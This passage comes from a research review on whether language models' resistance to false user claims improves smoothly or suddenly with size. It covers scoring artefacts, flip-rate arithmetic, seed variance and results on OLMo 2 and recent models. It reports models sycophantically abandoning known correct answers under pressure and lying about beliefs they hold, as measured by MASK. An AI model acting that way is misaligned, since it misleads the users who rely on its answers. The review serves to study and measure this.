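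The scoring may also penalise models for knowing more. MASK counts a lie when a model contradicts a belief that it states consistently in neutral conversations, so a model without a consistent belief can't be counted as lying. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs about half the questions and lies about 60% of those, or 30% of all questions. A second has consistent beliefs about 90% of the questions and lies about 40% of those, or 36% of all questions. The second model gets the lower honesty score, although it lies less often about what it believes. It isn't clear how much of the negative correlation comes from this.

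### Why the answers differ

| Study | Is there a right answer? | Which answers count? | Models | As size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, surveys | no | all | PaLM, base and tuned | agreement rises |
| Wei and colleagues, sums | yes | all, nearly all known | PaLM, tuned | models of all sizes give in |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | right on first try | mixed, several developers | no clear relation |
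| Ren and colleagues | yes | all, including those without a consistent belief | mixed, several developers | honesty falls |
| Seo and colleagues | yes | right on first try | four families, tuned | fewer right answers given up |
| De Marez and colleagues | yes | preferred to the bait and produced unaided | six families, base and tuned | flips fall in tuned models, no clear trend in base models |

The sharpest disagreement is between results on survey questions and results on factual ones, and it mostly disappears when opinions and facts are considered separately. A survey question has no correct answer to keep the model from agreeing with the user, so a better grasp of what the user thinks can only make agreement more likely. On a factual question, a larger model usually also has a firmer answer of its own, which can help it resist a false claim.

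The factual studies differ in how much pressure they put on models and in which models they compare. A professor's endorsement was enough to change even the largest PaLM model's answers about simple sums. Comparisons across developers also confound the effect of size with that of training, which can matter more, as QwQ-32B shows.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Where larger models resist false claims better, the improvement might be gradual or sudden. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, particularly when it appears too suddenly to predict from the small ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, researchers reported in 2022 that the ability to add three-digit numbers reliably appeared suddenly in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters.

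Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that sudden jumps in ability often come from how tests are scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A test that gives no partial credit can therefore make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

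"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, and the improvement with model size became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the right option as most probable.

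Flips are also scored as all-or-nothing, because a flip records only whether the truth margin fell below zero. Suppose a user's claim always lowers the margin by 3, and a model's margins before the claim follow a bell curve across questions. The table shows what happens as the average margin grows, for standard deviations of 1 and 3.

| Average truth margin | Average after the push | Flip rate, standard deviation 1 | Flip rate, standard deviation 3 |
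|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 98% | 75% |
| 2 | −1 | 84% | 63% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 16% | 37% |
| 5 | 2 | 2% | 25% |

A question flips if its margin is below 3. If the margins follow a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, that cutoff is one standard deviation below the average, so about 16% of questions flip. The average margin rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but someone who tested only the second and last models would see flips fall from 84% to 2% and might conclude that resistance appears at a threshold. The drop is much gentler in the last column because the questions differ more from one another, so how sudden the change looks depends partly on the choice of questions.

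These figures don't account for the filter for known facts, which would remove questions whose margins start below zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the filter would change each flip rate by less than a percentage point. With a standard deviation of 3, it would lower the first rate from 75% to 60%.

Flip rates can also miss progress. They showed no clear trend with size among the base models that De Marez and colleagues tested. But when the smallest and largest base models in each family were compared on the same items, the larger one had the higher margin after pressure 81% of the time.

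### Jumps that survive a finer score

Some researchers told Quanta Magazine that this argument doesn't settle the matter. Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, argued that for tasks like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Similarly, if a model wrongly tells someone that Australia's Parliament is in Sydney, they may book a flight to the wrong city even if the model only narrowly preferred Sydney to Canberra. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University said the argument doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even under continuous scores.

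Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps of this last kind in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and compared their scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On exam questions, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then started improving. The improvement began at the same loss when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size, so in this experiment loss was a better measure of capability than parameter count.

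Scores on trivia questions, by contrast, rose smoothly from the start. If resistance to false claims about simple facts develops the same way, models should gradually get better at maintaining that Canberra is Australia's capital, while questions that require more work could still have a threshold.

Truth margins may not grow smoothly either, because they depend on the wrong answer as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give this as a reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Training could raise the probability of "Canberra" but raise that of "Sydney" by more, which would shrink the margin even as the model's knowledge of Canberra appears to improve.

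### One training run per size

Chance can also create an apparent threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, some runs learned to add longer numbers than they had seen in training and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size, although no run succeeded below a minimum size.

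They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B after resetting part of the model and retraining it 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, one group of runs scored near zero because it failed to answer in multiple-choice format, and the other did at least as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above the guessing rate. The smaller model's runs still fell into two groups under a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the split.

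Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. If researchers train one model at each size, they have a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a threshold between the two. They also have a 9% chance of seeing the reverse. The comparisons of released models described above have this weakness because they include only one training run of each model. The surprising order of Qwen's 32B and 72B models might reflect luck, their later training or something about their size, and the published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

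Sudden jumps also appear within individual training runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which followed ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, on tasks such as repeating an earlier sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and some runs at the smallest sizes never did.

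Baherwani and colleagues traced these jumps to attention patterns that the model had just learned. When they copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version showed most of the improvement. Some tasks may also need a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without enough layers.

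These results show that some abilities have real thresholds, but they don't show that resistance is one of them. A model could suddenly learn to retrieve who said what, since that relies on attention, while its resistance to false claims about capital cities grows slowly. A conversation that required both abilities could then show a jump that a simple factual question would not.

### Checking for a threshold

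*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before calling an ability emergent, including using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt and looking for internal changes that precede the visible jump. The evidence that larger tuned models resist better passes some of these checks. De Marez and colleagues measured continuous margins under many kinds of pressure. They also sorted each model's questions into quarters by margin, and flip rates fell with model size in every quarter. This is good evidence of a trend, but not of a threshold, because they didn't look inside the models or repeat the training.

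Even with continuous scoring, flip rates can fall simply because a better model guesses less, and this can create a false threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B initially answered 36.9% of the harder questions correctly, where guessing among four options would get 25% right. The correction for guessing applied earlier to SYCON Bench, adjusted for four options, suggests that the model knew only about 16% of the answers, so more than half of its right answers would have been lucky guesses. The user overturned all of these guesses, but the model had no knowledge behind them to defend. By the same calculation, guesses made up about a fifth of QwQ-32B's right answers.

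Keeping only the questions that each model answers correctly can cause the opposite problem. On Seo and colleagues' geography questions, models abandoned 10.7% of their correct answers to the easiest questions and 43.2% of those to the hardest. Suppose a small model answers 100 easy questions correctly, and a larger one answers the same 100 plus 50 hard ones. If both abandon correct answers at these rates, the small model's overall rate is 10.7% and the larger model's is 21.5%. The larger model looks twice as sycophantic, although the two have the same rate on the 100 questions they share. Researchers can avoid this by comparing models only on shared questions, as De Marez and colleagues did for margins.

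### When a score has no room to move

A model that already gives an answer nearly every time can't give it much more often under pressure. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then had the user disagree with each answer. Half the reviews were fake, but GPT-4.1 called 92.5% of them genuine before any pressure. That figure could rise by at most 7.5 points, and it rose by 4. OpenAI's o3 started at 50.5% and rose by 11 points, so it seemed to shift more, but its figure also had more room to rise.

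o3, the more capable model, abandoned correct answers in 18% of trials and GPT-4.1 in only 13%, because o3 had more correct answers to begin with. It was right at first on 73.5% of the reviews and GPT-4.1 on 56%, so o3 abandoned about 24% of its correct answers and GPT-4.1 about 23%. Jittham also attributes the gap between 18% and 13% to this ceiling, but the user always argued for the opposite verdict, so GPT-4.1 could have switched its verdict in every trial. The supporting correlation across the six models is also close to zero, at −0.16.

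The study's numbers also aren't fully consistent. Based on its counts of abandoned and corrected answers, o3's accuracy should have fallen by 11.5 points, but the study reports a fall of 7. Small differences between the models it tested are therefore weak evidence.

Other tests are too easy or too hard to show much about which models resist best. The recent models Yang and colleagues tested adopted false claims about simple facts in only 1.3% of conversations, while nearly every model gave in on the false sums.

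### A different push gives a different threshold

The worked example above used a push of 3, which overturned half the answers of a model whose average margin was 3. The same model would flip on 2% of questions with a push of 1 and on 98% with a push of 5. A researcher who used only one of these pushes would conclude that models become robust at a low, moderate or high level of capability, depending on the push.

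Real pressures also vary in strength, sometimes in unexpected ways. Seo and colleagues compared 21 ways of presenting a claim. The most effective was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording lowered average accuracy by 29 points, compared with 16 for an outside expert's opinion, the next strongest. The wording may change the task, since a model could take "we" as an instruction to continue a shared view. Users' claims about their own expertise made almost no difference, consistent with Wang and colleagues' results. A test that used only users' claims of expertise could therefore miss most of the effect of an outside expert's opinion.

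Seo and colleagues also measured what happened when the user was right. Across the topics, models abandoned an average of 19.5% of their right answers after a wrong suggestion. When their first answer was wrong, they corrected it 52.8% of the time after a correct suggestion. Larger models in most families accepted correct suggestions more often, but the Ministral models were an exception. Larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer. A test that counted only abandoned right answers would show the improvement with size but not how models respond when their first answer is wrong.

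Some changes of answer may have little to do with persuasion. When a model answered correctly and the user agreed, the model still switched to a wrong answer 4.5% of the time. Unstable answers, prompt wording or the automatic marking could explain this, and similar changes presumably inflate the flip rate when the user is wrong.

### OLMo 2 on both kinds of test

If models had to understand false belief to resist a user, those that score near chance on false-belief stories should give up known facts when a user contradicts them. OLMo 2 is the most useful model family for checking this because researchers have tested it on both abilities.

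The 7B and 13B models rose above chance on Rivière and colleagues' false-belief passages during pretraining, but the 1B model barely improved. De Marez and colleagues describe a single crossover on the pressure test as OLMo 2 models get larger, but their text doesn't give each model's flip rate.

The published results don't establish whether OLMo 2 1B keeps its known answers under pressure. Some models that score near chance on false-belief passages probably do. In the paired comparison, base models of all sizes together kept 76.7% of their known answers under pressure, while Trott and colleagues' 41 open-weight models averaged 56.4% on the false-belief passages, not far above the guessing rate of 50%. But the two studies didn't test the same set of models, and the averages don't show how any one model performed.

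Even matching results for each OLMo model would be only suggestive. Larger models in the family tend to have more knowledge and do better on false-belief passages, so both could improve with size without one depending on the other. The tests also differ, since the model finishes a story in one and chooses between two lettered answers in the other.

A better test would measure false-belief accuracy and resistance at many checkpoints of the same models and compare only checkpoints with similar truth margins. If false-belief accuracy still predicted resistance, the connection would be less likely to be a side effect of knowing more. A single model that scored at chance on false beliefs but reliably kept the answers it knew would show that resistance doesn't require the ability to track false beliefs.

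### The newest models

Developers of leading closed models usually don't disclose parameter counts, so researchers have to judge capability by other measures, such as accuracy without pressure. Recent results suggest that resistance still depends heavily on the situation. In Basta and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna Pro gave up only 5% of its correct answers to users who claimed expertise, but it also rejected 44% of valid corrections. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped adopting false answers to puzzles once they could reason at length. The same model can therefore appear above or below a supposed threshold depending on how much it is allowed to reason.

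What a model has been told about the user can also affect whether it agrees with a false claim. In an October 2026 study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for particular fictional users, with claims about facts, morals, the users themselves and other subjects. Placing the matching user's profile directly before the message raised wrong agreement, the study's main measure, by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

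An earlier conversation with a fictional user also raised sycophancy, even when someone else wrote the message. A long piece of neutral, analytical text lowered it slightly, so prompt length can't explain the increase. The results combine factual claims with other kinds, so the effect on factual sycophancy alone could be larger or smaller. The profile doesn't change a model's parameters or training, but a model that passes a test with no information about the user may still give in more often once it has a memory of the user.
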